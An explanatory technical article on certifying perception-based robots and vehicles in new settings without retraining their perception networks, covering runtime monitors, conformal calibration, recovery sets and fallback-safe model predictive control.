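# Certifying the Safety of a Perception-Based System in a New Setting Without Retraining Its Perception Network

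## Why a trained perception network is a safety problem in a new setting

Many robots, aircraft and road vehicles navigate using a perception network, a neural network trained to estimate the machine's position and surroundings from camera images or other rich sensor data. The network usually works well in conditions that resemble its training data but may do very badly elsewhere. Certifying the machine for a new setting means showing that it will stay within its safety limits there, with a probability fixed in advance. Engineers can try to do this by improving the network, or by leaving it unchanged and building safety into the system around it.

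Taxiing an aircraft is a simple task that illustrates the problem. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) trained a network on 40,000 labelled images of clear mornings. The network uses the view from an onboard camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline and its heading error, the angle between the aircraft's direction and the runway's. A steering program uses both estimates to keep the aircraft near the centreline. The researchers then simulated 20 runs in which rain began after 20 seconds of clear weather. The estimates had small, tolerable errors before the rain but became too inaccurate as soon as it began, and the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs.

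Nothing on board had broken. A few terms from control engineering help explain what happened. The *state* is the set of numbers that describe the aircraft's situation at a given moment, which here are its distance from the centreline, heading error and speed. The steering program has only an *estimate* of the true state, and most of that estimate comes from the network. The *controller* is the rule that turns the estimate into a steering or throttle command. The command moves the aircraft, the camera gets a new view, the network computes a new estimate, and the controller issues the next command. This cycle is the *feedback loop*.

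Feedback corrects for brief errors in the estimate, but not for lasting ones. If the estimate is half a metre out in one image and accurate in the next, the next command makes up for it. Let y be the true distance from the centreline, ŷ the estimate, and e = y − ŷ the error. The controller brings ŷ to zero, at which point y equals e. If rain shifts the estimate by a steady 7 metres, even a controller that works perfectly will take the aircraft 7 metres from the centreline, past the 6-metre limit, and hold it there because the estimate is zero.

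Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that engineers train a network on shuffled images from many trips, whereas a vehicle on any one trip will probably meet a single kind of weather. Because bad weather tends to last, the network's errors come in long runs.

### Why nobody can bound the error in advance

The usual term for the rainy images is *out-of-distribution*, meaning that they are unlike the training data. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 paper that the field has no agreed definition of the term, and they separate two ideas that often share the name. A distributional shift is a change in the statistics of the data, as when a drone's network learns from daytime images and then flies at night, or when a pedestrian detector moves to a country with more pedestrians. Functional uncertainty concerns how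 far to trust each individual output of a particular network. A network can fail on a rare input even when the distribution has not shifted, because the training set held too few examples like it. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues conclude in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) that a good warning device catches wrong outputs, since some out-of-distribution inputs are harmless and some familiar-looking ones are dangerous. The size of e is what matters for the aircraft, and how odd the image looks is at best a clue to it.

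For many sensors, engineers can work out how large e can get and leave room for it, because they have a formula linking the state to the sensor's reading and limits on the noise. They can't do this for a camera image, which depends on the aircraft's position and heading but also on the sun, puddles, snow on the tarmac and drops on the lens. Even after each image was shrunk to 256 by 128 grey pixels, the taxiing network still took in 32,768 numbers at a time. Nobody can write down from physics how rain changes those numbers, let alone how the changes affect a network that learned from examples and has no specification to check it against.

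Some researchers have instead used data to learn a bound on the estimate's error as a function of the state, such as the maximum error at a given distance and heading. Sinha and colleagues object that this works only as long as the same state keeps producing the same image. Rain, for example, changes the image without changing the state. The network's own confidence score can't replace the bound either, because a neural network can give a wrong answer with high confidence, as Ferreira and colleagues note.

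A system also loses information when its vision fails. The taxiing aircraft still has encoders that measure its speed correctly, but many different positions are compatible with the same speed. A smarter controller could not recover the missing information, because nothing else on board provides it.

### Deployment contexts and the meaning of "safe"

Conditions in a new setting usually vary. An aircraft whose perception network was trained on American runways will encounter sun on some days in Europe and drizzle on others, in proportions that depend on the place and season. Sinha and colleagues therefore treat a *deployment context* as a probability distribution over environments, with one environment drawn at the start of each run. In the taxiing simulations, an environment consists of the weather type, its severity, and when visibility begins to drop, so rain that starts halfway down the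 runway is already part of the environment drawn for that run.

On this definition, a context includes how often each condition occurs, so "this runway in autumn, with rain on one trip in five" is a context but "rain" alone is not. Two airports with the same kinds of weather in different proportions are, strictly, two contexts. A context is new when it differs from the distribution behind the training data.

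Safety gets an equally definite meaning. Let xₜ be the state at time step t and uₜ the command. Let X be the set of allowed states (for the aircraft, those within 6 metres of the centreline) and U the set of allowed commands. Given a *risk tolerance* δ, the system is safe if

Prob(xₜ ∈ X and uₜ ∈ U at every step t from 0 to the time limit) ≥ 1 − δ.

With δ = 0.1, at most one run in ten may break a limit, on average.

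The probability in this definition applies to the whole run, so the requirement is much stricter than a high probability of staying within the limits at each step. A controller that kept its limits with 99% probability at each step, independently of the others, would complete a 60-step run without a breach only about 55% of the time. But the definition is also lenient, because it averages over the whole context. If fog occurs on one trip in fifty, a system that fails on every foggy trip and no others still passes at δ = 0.02. An operator who cares about fog would have to define foggy trips as a separate context.

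### What an operator can do about a new context

The simplest option is to trust the network as it is. This causes no problems until the weather changes, and the 20 rainy runs give an idea of how badly the network could perform after that. Those runs put the network in rain on purpose, and it would do much better in a mostly dry context. But the operator would have no sound way to tell how much better before using it on the runway.

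Many engineers would first try retraining the network. Sinha and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that even simple methods of adapting a network to data from the new setting often bring drastic improvements. But collecting data by running robots is expensive and brings diminishing returns. The clear-morning network alone took 40,000 images, each labeled with the correct distance and heading. A network trained on both the old and new recordings may also still rely on the same accidental patterns, and it may be no better in the extremely rare cases where it fails.

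Even successful retraining, which lowers the network's average error, does not give the operator a bound on the probability that a run stays on the runway. Someone has to establish that bound separately for the new network, and then again at the next airport.

The opposite approach is to never let safety depend on the network. Control engineers do this with safety filters, which override a learned controller's command whenever it would take the system out of a region that a trusted backup can keep safe. Sinha and colleagues describe this as a "zero-confidence" view of learned components. Safety filters also require an accurate state from some source, and without the network the aircraft has only its speed. An aircraft that may never rely on the network to find the centreline could do little except stand still. Machines with other sensors are less restricted. Ferreira and colleagues describe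 a car's emergency brake that reads only a laser signal. It cannot tell a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, so it would have to stop for every object in its path, even when slowing down a little would be enough.

The remaining option is to certify the unchanged network inside a larger system that uses its estimates while they are good and always has a safe way out for when they are not. The operator must carry out *calibration runs*, trials in the new setting in which instruments record the true state. Some runs must include real perception failures, because the warning device's alarm level is set from them. The system also moves more cautiously, since it may only go where it has a safe way out, and it will end some trips unnecessarily. In return, the operator gets a stated probability of safety. The strength of this guarantee depends on the amount of calibration data, not on the size of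 the network. This is an advantage over retraining, which generally needs more data for a more complex network.

This option is based on what Sinha and colleagues called in 2022 a system-level view of out-of-distribution data. Machine learning researchers mostly study how far a model's accuracy drops on unfamiliar inputs. A robot's operator needs to know whether the robot will crash, and accuracy is a poor guide to that. Their example is a delivery drone whose network misses an object it has never seen. Missing an unusual bird far away has little effect, but if the drone misses a nearby tree, it may hit it, even though the two mistakes could count the same in an accuracy score.

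At the system level, detection is only part of the job, because a drone in the air must also respond to the alarm. Landing may be safe, but not over a busy road, so the monitor, the controller and the fallback must be designed together. The 2022 paper called certifying such a combination, in systems as complex as the drone, a "broadly understudied problem" and said that provable guarantees are virtually out of reach without restrictive assumptions. The 2023 design, by three of the same researchers, addresses that problem under explicit assumptions.

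### Simple backups and novelty detectors

Guarding a complicated component with a simple one is an old idea in engineering. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains it with two sorting programs, a fast one that is too complex to verify and a slow one that has been proven correct. The fast program runs first, and a checker tests whether its output is in order. If the output is not in order, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the user always gets a correct list and usually gets it quickly.

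Control systems cannot always check a command this way, because there may be no quick test of whether a steering command is "correct". The *Simplex architecture* checks the command's consequences. A complex controller runs the system as long as its commands keep the state within the region that a simple, trusted controller can handle, and the architecture rejects any command that might take the state outside that region. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller is based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had by then been in use for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range that the secondary controller can stabilise.

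*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2014) later made the switch itself more rigorous by showing how to derive monitors through mathematical proof from a verified model of the system. The monitors compare the running system with the model, and a verified fail-safe action takes over when the two differ. The guarantee requires a limit on how far reality can deviate from the model.

A Simplex monitor needs an aircraft's position to judge whether the backup controller could still keep the aircraft safe. If the position estimate is wrong, the monitor may detect no problem while the aircraft rolls onto the grass.

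Roboticists responded by monitoring the network's input. In *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, Richter and Roy (2017) gave a vision-guided robot an autoencoder, a second network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. It reconstructs familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests that the scene is new. The robot then stops using its learned predictions and reverts to a slower, safe behaviour. In familiar surroundings it drove 50% faster than a robot that always used the safe behaviour, which is a reasonable measure of the speed lost by never relying on the network.

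Sinha and colleagues find two gaps in this line of work. Its fallbacks either suit only one application or, like handing control to a human, are assumed to be always safe. If the drone over the road makes an emergency landing at the wrong moment, it creates a new hazard. The second gap is in the detector. Reconstruction error has no fixed meaning, so somebody has to decide how large an error is too large, and the method does not give the probability that a real failure will go undetected at the chosen threshold.

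NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter from the US road safety regulator to Tesla, concerns the driver-assistance software Full Self-Driving, whose fallback is the person at the wheel. The regulator is examining whether the software may fail to detect that poor visibility has degraded it, and to alert the driver in time to respond. NHTSA counted nine crashes in the preliminary inquiry, one of them fatal. Sriram and Shepardson reported for Reuters in March 2026 that the visibility conditions were common ones such as glare and dust. The investigation has not established a defect. A human driver is a safe fallback only if the warning leaves enough time to take over, so it is hard to judge the quality of the detector and the safety of the fallback separately.

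Sinha and colleagues treat them together in their design. Engineers first choose an *error set*, the range of perception errors that the controller must tolerate. Any error outside it is a *perception fault*. The controller uses *model predictive control* (MPC), which means that at each time step it plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action and plans again. It also computes a *fallback plan*, which starts with the same action as the task plan but relies only on the *fallback measurement*, the limited information that stays correct when the network fails. For the aircraft, this is the speed. The fallback plan must end in a *recovery set*, a set of safe states in which the system can remain indefinitely without the network, such as standing still on the runway. The controller may take only actions that keep such a plan available. A *runtime monitor* tracks an *anomaly score*, here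 the rebuilding error of an autoencoder, and raises an alarm when the score is too high. *Conformal calibration* sets the alarm level by ranking the scores from faults in the calibration runs, which limits the probability of a missed fault without assumptions about how the scores are distributed. After an alarm, the controller stops using the network's estimates and carries out the fallback plan from the previous time step, which brakes the aircraft to a halt.

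## The fallback plan that works without the perception network

After an alarm, the speed is the only reading that the taxiing aircraft can still trust. Sinha and colleagues write such a fallback measurement as

yₜ = g(xₜ) at every time step t ≥ 0,

where g is a known function of the true state. From here on, y stands for this measurement and d for the aircraft's distance from the centreline. The aircraft's state is (d, θ, v), where θ is the heading error and v the speed, and g simply picks out v. The equation has no error term and allows no exceptions, so it amounts to assuming that the speed reading is exact and never fails.

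The controller can't work out the rest of the state from the speed, however long it records it. In the model that Sinha and colleagues use, d changes at the rate v sin θ, steering changes θ, and only the throttle and brakes change v. An aircraft on the centreline and another 5 metres to the side, pointing at the grass, will have identical speed records if they start at the same speed and receive the same throttle commands. Control engineers call such a system *unobservable*. Sinha and colleagues consider only unobservable systems. If y determined the state, an ordinary estimator could replace the network.

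The controller also has its last estimate from before the alarm. If the perception error was still inside the error set at that point, the estimate was off by at most 1.3 metres and 7 degrees. But the estimate quickly becomes outdated. If it put the aircraft on the centreline and pointing straight down the runway, the aircraft might roll on at 5 metres per second without steering. With a true heading 7 degrees off, it would drift sideways at 0.61 metres per second. Starting 1.3 metres off the centreline in that direction, it would cross the 6-metre limit in under eight seconds. A plan that uses only y therefore has to end somewhere the missing information no longer matters.

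### Recovery sets and recovery policies

To define such a place, let the system move according to xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ), where w is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, from a known set W. A *recovery policy* πᵣ is a rule that turns the fallback measurement into an allowed command. A set Xᵣ of allowed states is a *recovery set* under that policy if

f(x, πᵣ(g(x)), w) ∈ Xᵣ for every x ∈ Xᵣ and every w ∈ W.

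In words, if the system is anywhere in Xᵣ and the policy chooses the command, the system is still in Xᵣ one step later, whatever the wind does. The same holds for every later step, so the system stays in Xᵣ as long as the policy keeps choosing the commands. Control theorists call this property *robust positive invariance*. Since Xᵣ contains only allowed states, the system doesn't break any limits while it stays there.

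Invariant sets are common in control engineering, but the policy usually has access to the whole state and can respond to each state differently. Here it receives only g(x), so it gives the same command in all states with the same reading, and that command must keep the system in the set from every one of them. This rules out most candidate sets. For example, one candidate is the set of all states in which the aircraft rolls at 5 metres per second within 6 metres of the centreline. The aircraft may need to steer right near the left edge and left near the right edge, but the reading is 5 metres per second in both places, so no policy that receives only the speed can keep the aircraft in that set.

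The fallback plan brings the aircraft from its current state to the recovery set in a fixed number of steps. The recovery policy then takes over.

### Three recoveries

For the aircraft, the recovery set is all states with v = 0 and d within 6 metres. The policy is to command zero, which in this model means full braking and no steering. A stopped aircraft has v sin θ = 0 whatever its heading, so d cannot change. The controller still has no access to d or θ, but neither affects the motion of a stopped aircraft.

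The controller plans from estimates, which creates a small problem. An aircraft parked 5.5 metres from the centreline is safe, but an estimate with a tolerable error could place it at 6.8 metres, outside the set, and the planner might then find no valid plan. Sinha and colleagues therefore also trigger the fallback whenever the planner fails, and they report no such difficulty in their simulations.

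Their second example is a drone that moves in a vertical plane. Internal sensors measure its tilt and velocities, while a camera supplies its horizontal position and height. In one task the drone has to stay inside a box 20 metres wide and 4 metres high. Hovering is unsafe if the camera fails, because the simulated wind can shift the drone by about a third of a metre per second without affecting the velocity reading. A drone hovering in the middle of the box could drift into a side wall after about 30 seconds. The recovery set is therefore a set of landed states, with the motors off. The simulation counts the drone as landed once it touches the ground slowly and nearly level, and then holds it in place, so its position is still unknown but no longer changes.

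In another task the same drone is landing by camera, and it recovers by climbing. The only constraint is that it must not hit the ground. The policy uses the tilt reading to level the drone and adds a little extra thrust. The paper describes the recovery set as all states at a height of 2 metres or more. The drone has no height reading, but it rises from every state in the set, and the model has nothing overhead for it to hit. The set must also limit speed and tilt, since Sinha and colleagues say that they verified its invariance, and a drone falling fast at 2 metres would drop out of the set before the thrust took hold. A real drone couldn't climb for ever because its battery would run out, but the simulated run lasts only eight seconds, and the definition of safety covers only the run.

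### When stopping or landing is itself a hazard

The two drones have the same sensors and lose the same information, but one has to descend and the other has to climb. The safety of an end state depends on its surroundings, so an engineer can't choose the fallback from the list of working sensors alone. In the task inside the box, the drone flies to a goal in the air across a busy road, a strip 2 metres wide where it must not come down. A comparison controller that flew normally and looked for a landing plan only after the camera failed crash-landed on the road.

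The definition also covers only hazards written into the set of allowed states. For the aircraft, that set limits the distance from the centreline but leaves out other traffic. An aircraft stopped on the runway is therefore in its recovery set even if another aircraft is about to land there. To rule this out, an engineer would have to include traffic in the model, or the airport would have to keep the runway clear during every trial and trip.

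The road also splits the safe ground into two regions. Before the crossing, the drone must be able to land on the near side without using its camera, and after the crossing, on the far side. To switch between these fallback plans, the controller needs a state along the way from which the drone can reach both sides. If the road is too wide, no such state exists, and a controller that requires a fallback will not let the drone cross. Separate recovery sets thus restrict where the machine may go, and can make the task impossible if it lies on the other side.

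Sometimes no recovery set exists. With only a speed measurement, a car in the middle lane of a motorway cannot stay in its lane for long, and if it stops, the cars behind may hit it. More calibration data would not help, because the alarm would still have no safe fallback to trigger. The operator could add a sensor to extend y, such as a radar that measures the gap ahead, or could keep the car to roads with a hard shoulder that it can reach without the perception network.

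A fixed-wing aircraft in flight can't stop either. Gyroscopes, an altimeter and an airspeed sensor might let it fly a level circle, but it would drift with the wind and eventually run out of fuel. In an empty sky it would still be safe for a while, perhaps long enough for a remote pilot to take over. This temporary safety is useful but weaker than invariance. The 2023 design also has no way to resume normal operation if the camera recovers.

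The idea suits robot arms poorly for a different reason. Bajcsy (2026), in lecture notes on runtime monitoring, calls recovery zones "a bit strange" for manipulation, although they make sense for a drone. An arm halfway through pouring hot water has no obvious region to retreat to, and if it freezes, the water keeps pouring.

### Earlier designs that keep an escape open

Spacecraft engineers have long planned approaches around the possibility of an abort. A craft approaching a space station must not hit it, even if some or all of the craft's thrusters fail. An approach is *passively safe* if, from any point along it, the craft would drift clear of the station with its engines off. *Abort-Safe Spacecraft Rendezvous on Elliptic Orbits* (Aguilar Marsillach, Di Cairano and Weiss, 2022) requires passive safety with respect to two exclusion zones around the International Space Station, first a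 large ellipsoid and then a smaller sphere inside it. On the last stretch, passive safety may be impossible because the craft has to reach the station, so the paper requires only that the remaining thrusters could still steer the craft away.

They find the dangerous states by working backwards from the exclusion zone. They first compute the states from which the craft enters the zone one step later whatever the working thrusters do, then the states that lead into those, and so on. Each combination of working thrusters has its own set of dangerous states, and a craft with eight thrusters has 256 combinations. MPC then steers the craft around those sets. Sinha and colleagues cite an earlier version, *Abort-Safe Spacecraft Rendezvous in case of Partial Thrust Failure* (Aguilar Marsillach, Di Cairano and Weiss, 2020). It gives the controller the full state and the set of thrusts still available,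 so the controller doesn't have to work out what has failed. The escape has to work for a chosen number of steps. *Fast, Safe, and Propellant-Efficient Spacecraft Planning under Clohessy-Wiltshire-Hill Dynamics* (2016) comes closer to a recovery set. It requires every point of the approach to allow an escape to a higher or lower circular orbit, and it uses invariant sets to make the safety horizon effectively infinite.

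Passive safety was designed for engine failure, but it would also protect a spacecraft that had lost its navigation camera, because a drifting spacecraft issues no commands and so needs no measurements.

For a car, the sudden change may be a patch of ice. In *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles*, Alsterda, Brown and Gerdes (2019) tested a controller on a Volkswagen GTI that computed two plans at every step, one assuming snow (a friction coefficient of 0.25) and the other ice (0.10). The two plans had to share their first steering command, as the fallback and task plans do in the method of Sinha and colleagues. With an ordinary controller, the car followed the centreline into a left turn covered with polished ice, lost control and slid through the road boundary. By then no manoeuvre could have saved it. With the contingency controller, the car swung wide and turned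 in early, and it drifted only 20 centimetres beyond the road edge.

That is much better, but it is still a breach. The controller was penalized for violating its limits but not prevented from doing so, and its simplified tyre model sometimes predicted more grip than the ice provided. A plan that is safe in the model is also safe on the road only if the model accounts for the worst possible road conditions.

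The idea closest to the recovery set is the *eyes-closed safety kernel*, from Laine, Chiu and Tomlin's *Eyes-Closed Safety Kernels* (2020). They consider a car whose own state is always known but which may lose track of another moving object. From the object's last known position, they compute everywhere it could be at each later moment, which gives a region that grows with time. The kernel is the set of all starting states from which the car can avoid this growing region without observing the object again. As long as the car stays inside the kernel, it can lose track of the object at any moment and still avoid it.

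In the worked example, the car is a third faster than the object and can turn more sharply, so it can escape unless the two already overlap or it is heading towards the object and can't turn away in time. The guarantee lasts for a set period after the car loses sight of the object, here five seconds, or indefinitely if the computed result stops changing, as it nearly does here. A car among faster vehicles and between crash barriers would have far fewer ways to escape. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so the method suits small models.

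| Design | What fails | What the controller still knows | How it learns of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort-safe rendezvous | Thrusters | The full state | It receives the set of available thrusts |
| Contingency MPC | Tyre grip | The full state | Engineers name the emergency in advance, and there is no switch |
| Eyes-closed kernel | Sight of another object | Its own state | Detection is instant |
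| Fallback plan of the 2023 design | The perception network | The fallback measurement | A calibrated monitor raises an alarm, and may miss |

Laine and colleagues acknowledge that they leave detection to others and that their guarantee covers only the losses the car notices. If the car notices a loss a second late, it begins its escape from outdated information, and the kernel does not account for this delay. It is fairly reasonable to assume reliable detection for a thruster, since the craft can compare the thrust it ordered with the acceleration it got. No such comparison is available when a perception network gives a confident wrong answer. Sinha and colleagues also object that many earlier designs treat the system as perfect until it fails, whereas a network is always slightly wrong, so they need an error set as well as a monitor.

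### Fallback goals proposed by multimodal models

In all these designs, engineers specify the safe end states and the hazards in advance. This is practical for a runway but hard for a city, where a flat roof that is a good landing place one day may be on fire the next. FORTRESS, a system that Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) present in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, uses multimodal AI models, which process both images and text, for part of this task.

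While the drone flies normally, a vision-language model receives a camera image and an instruction such as "point to empty, horizontal building roofs". It returns points in the image, which the system converts into positions in space and stores as possible goals. Another model lists the kinds of trouble the drone might meet, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature". The system also has many descriptions of scenes that were safe in the past. An embedding model, which turns text into vectors so that similar meanings lie close together, measures how near each safe description is to each kind of trouble. A new scene counts as dangerous if it is unusually near to a kind of trouble compared with the safe scenes. After an alarm, a planner searches for a path to a stored goal that avoids dangerous scenes and physical obstacles.

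Ganai and colleagues tested the danger classifier on synthetic descriptions for boats and road vehicles, and on scenes that an ANYmal, a four-legged robot, recorded in a room under construction. They scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of dangerous scenes it caught and the share of safe scenes it let through. With the best embedding model for each dataset, it scored 0.97 for boats, 0.90 for vehicles and 0.90 for the robot. A general-purpose model asked directly whether each scene was safe scored at most 0.83, 0.86 and 0.87. On the robot's data, the classifier learned to treat a person on a ladder as dangerous, but a person or a ladder alone as safe.

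A different embedding model scored best on each dataset, and on the robot's data the other two in the main comparison scored only 0.73 and 0.66. An operator in a new place would have to choose one without knowing which would do best. Balanced accuracy also gives equal weight to missing dangerous scenes and rejecting safe ones. On the robot's data, the best embedding model missed 18% of the dangerous scenes, while OpenAI's o4-mini, asked directly, missed none but wrongly rejected 30% of the safe ones. The slower, more cautious o4-mini might be the better fallback if it could answer in time.

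The system does most of the work in advance because it would take too long after an alarm. On the drone, finding goals took 5.8 seconds on average, and listing kinds of trouble took between 3.7 and 15.7 seconds, depending on the model. After an alarm, the drone only has to run the danger check, which takes about 0.01 seconds, and the path search, which takes 1.3 seconds. A hovering drone can wait that long, but a car at motorway speed would travel about 40 metres in the meantime.

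In the driving simulator CARLA, a simulated drone had to land on city roofs, some of which held people or vehicles. FORTRESS produced a safe plan in more than 90% of cases and failed when every roof held something dangerous. An adapted version of AESOP, an earlier system with landing places fixed in advance, planned paths close to a rooftop party. Another baseline kept 4 metres away from every detected object and often found no path. In a demonstration among model buildings, a real quadrotor passed over a burning roof, a construction site and a car park and landed on a roof garden.

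Only the last step has a safety guarantee. Ganai and colleagues prove that the drone reaches the goal without entering a marked hazard if it follows its path to within a known error, the planner widens every hazard by more than that error and places its waypoints close enough together, and the drone can stay in the goal region once it gets there. The proof assumes that the hazards are marked correctly. The classifier's conformal threshold does not guarantee this, because the system sets it from safe descriptions alone. The threshold limits how often the classifier rejects a safe scene, separately for each kind of trouble, but not how often it accepts a dangerous one.

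FORTRESS also solves a different problem from the taxiing aircraft's. It helps when the planned route has become dangerous, but not when perception fails, because it still needs its cameras and object detectors after the alarm. In the hardware test, a motion-capture system gave the drone its exact position. FORTRESS also starts looking for a way out only after the alarm, when there may not be one. Multimodal models might still help the 2023 design if they proposed recovery sets before the run and engineers checked them. Ganai and colleagues leave moving goals, such as a gap in the next lane of traffic, to future work, so FORTRESS doesn't solve the motorway case either.

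### When the camera and the fallback sensor fail together

Weather that blinds a camera can also cause a wheel encoder to give the wrong speed. The encoder counts the turns of a wheel, so it gives the aircraft's speed only while the tyre grips. Hard braking on a snowy runway can lock the wheel, and the encoder then reads zero while the aircraft is still sliding. A reading of zero is supposed to mean that the aircraft has reached its recovery set. Two of the seven kinds of visual disturbance in the taxiing simulations involved snow, but Sinha and colleagues had the encoders return the correct speed throughout. Their experiments therefore assume, without testing, that the camera and encoder never fail together.

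How much harm a wrong reading does depends on how the fallback uses it. The stopped aircraft and the landed drone receive the same command whatever y is. The aircraft's braking plan was also a fixed series of commands in these tests, so the encoder mattered mainly for the plan's starting speed. The climbing drone is more vulnerable because it keeps correcting its tilt from y, and a faulty tilt sensor could turn it over. Where there is a choice, a recovery that doesn't use sensor readings is more robust. But snow also lengthens the braking distance, which makes the model f wrong even if the speed reading is perfect.

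The effect on the guarantee is easy to bound. Let F be the event that y is wrong at some point in a run, and suppose that runs with a correct y break a limit with probability at most δ. Then

Prob(a run breaks a limit) ≤ δ + Prob(F).

If the encoders fail in one run in a thousand for reasons unrelated to visual disturbances, this adds only 0.001 to the bound. A shared cause, such as snow, can add far more. In the simulated context, a third of the runs had some visual disturbance. If the seven kinds of disturbance were equally likely, snow occurred in about 9.5% of all runs. If the encoders misread the speed in each of those, a bound of 0.1 would rise to almost 0.2.

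Calibrating the monitor would not reveal the problem, because the alarm level is set from the network's errors and the anomaly scores that went with them. However, the calibration runs also record the true state, so the operator can use the same runs to check the encoders. If 100 runs go by without a bad reading, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of runs in that context have one. Bad readings could still take up a large part of the 5% of runs that are allowed to be unsafe when the system is supposed to be safe in 95%.

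Engineers can drop the assumption that y is exact by writing yₜ = g(xₜ) + nₜ, where the error nₜ lies in a known range, and requiring the recovery set to be invariant for every error in that range. Spacecraft planners have taken steps in this direction. *Projection-free computation of robust controllable sets with constrained zonotopes* (2024) requires an escape that works despite limited thrust and imperfect knowledge of the state after the failure. Vinod, Weiss and Di Cairano (2022), in *Abort-safe spacecraft rendezvous under stochastic actuation and navigation uncertainty*, allow for measurement noise, but can then guarantee a safe recovery only with high probability.

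Small errors are manageable in this way, but a locked wheel causes a large one, because the encoder reads zero while the aircraft is still moving at 5 metres per second. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves that the guarantee of a monitor with a fallback fails abruptly once an attacker controls enough of the measurements. A locked wheel is easier to detect than an attacker, because an accelerometer would show the aircraft slowing gradually while the encoder reading dropped to zero almost at once.

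## Robust control that keeps the fallback plan within reach

A plan for stopping the aircraft without its camera helps only if the aircraft still has room to stop when the alarm comes. While the camera is still working, the controller therefore has to look ahead and rule out any command that would leave the aircraft unable to stop on the runway. It has to do this using an estimate of the aircraft's position that is slightly wrong even in clear weather. Sinha and colleagues therefore use *robust* MPC, in which a plan is valid only if it works for every combination of perception errors and disturbances within stated limits.

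### From the error set to a tube

Let xₜ be the state at time t, x̂ₜ its estimate, and eₜ = xₜ − x̂ₜ the error. For the taxiing aircraft, the error set E contains every error of at most 1.3 metres in distance and 7 degrees in heading. More generally, Sinha and colleagues use sets of the form ‖De‖∞ ≤ α, so no entry of De may exceed α in absolute value. The matrix D sets the relative sizes of the limits on the different errors, and α scales them all.

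Errors inside E don't have to be random or average out to zero. An estimate that always places the aircraft 1.2 metres too far to the left is acceptable. This matters because vision networks' errors are often biased. *Robust Model Predictive Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles with Perception-based Observers* (2025) similarly designs a controller to handle noise whose mean is not zero, and criticises the common assumption that perception noise follows a bell curve.

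The controller plans from estimates, so it has to work out how the estimates will change. Replacing each true state in xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ) with the estimate plus its error gives

x̂ₜ₊₁ = f(x̂ₜ + eₜ, uₜ, wₜ) − eₜ₊₁.

Under this equation, even a parked aircraft can seem to move 2.6 metres if the estimate is 1.3 metres too far left in one image and 1.3 metres too far right in the next.

Now suppose that the controller is considering a fallback plan with n commands, u₀ to uₙ₋₁. Each command may be a fixed number or a rule that reacts to the fallback measurement. The controller can't predict the next estimates exactly, but it can compute sets that must contain them:

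R̂₀ = {x̂ₜ}

The set R̂ₖ₊₁ consists of all values of f(x̂ + e, uₖ, w) − e′, where x̂ is in R̂ₖ, w is in W, and e and e′ are both in E.

The true state may differ from the estimate by one more error, so the set for the true state is Rₖ = R̂ₖ ⊕ E, where ⊕ means adding every element of one set to every element of the other. Control engineers call the sequence R₀, R₁, …, Rₙ a *tube* because it surrounds the planned path and usually widens along it. As long as errors and disturbances stay within their bounds, the true state k steps from now lies in Rₖ.

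In each step of 0.15 seconds, the wind can push the simulated drone from the previous section sideways by up to 5 centimetres. The drone's position estimate can also be off by up to 5 centimetres in each direction at both the start and the end of the step. The tube for the estimate therefore grows by about 15 centimetres on each side per step. After ten steps, or 1.5 seconds, it extends about 1.5 metres to each side, although the wind could have moved the drone by only half a metre.

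### Two plans with the same first command

At every time step, the controller looks for two plans at once. The task plan carries on with the job, such as taxiing at 5 metres per second, and the fallback plan leads to the recovery set. The pair must meet four conditions:

- The sets R₀ to Rₙ₋₁ of the fallback plan's tube all lie inside X, the set of allowed states.
- Every command that the fallback plan could issue along the tube is an allowed command.
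- The last set, Rₙ, lies inside the recovery set.
- Both plans start with the same command.

Among the pairs that meet these conditions, the controller picks the one with the best task plan. The fallback plan only has to be safe, so a slow or uncomfortable fallback doesn't lower a pair's ranking.

The task plan and the fallback plan must share their first command so that the fallback plan still works after the controller carries out that command. Suppose instead that the task plan began with another second at full speed and the fallback plan began with braking. After that second, the aircraft would be further down the runway and moving faster than the fallback plan allowed for, possibly in a state outside the tube. When the plans share the first command, the fallback plan has to be "one more second at full speed, then brake", and the controller may continue at full speed only if that plan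 also ends safely. If the alarm comes a second later, the next command in the fallback plan is to brake, and the aircraft is in a state from which braking works.

The plans can differ after the first command because the controller will have made a new pair of plans by then. Requiring them to agree for longer would slow the aircraft for no benefit, and if they had to agree throughout, the task plan would be to stop.

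When the alarm comes, the controller discards the current estimate, which could be wrong by any amount, and returns to the fallback plan from the previous time step. It has already carried out that plan's first command, so it follows the remaining n − 1 commands and then switches to the recovery policy. An early alarm wastes a trip but doesn't endanger the aircraft. An alarm even one step late is dangerous, because in that step the controller replaces a good fallback plan with one based on a false estimate.

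### Why a valid plan always exists

Theorem 1 of Sinha and colleagues gives three main conditions under which this procedure is safe. The controller must find a valid pair of plans at the start, the monitor must not raise an alarm at the first step (when there is no earlier plan to use), and no perception fault may occur before the alarm. Under these conditions, the controller can find a valid pair at every step until the alarm, and the system stays within its limits at all times, including after the alarm. The theorem contains no probabilities; they come in only with the monitor, which may miss a fault.

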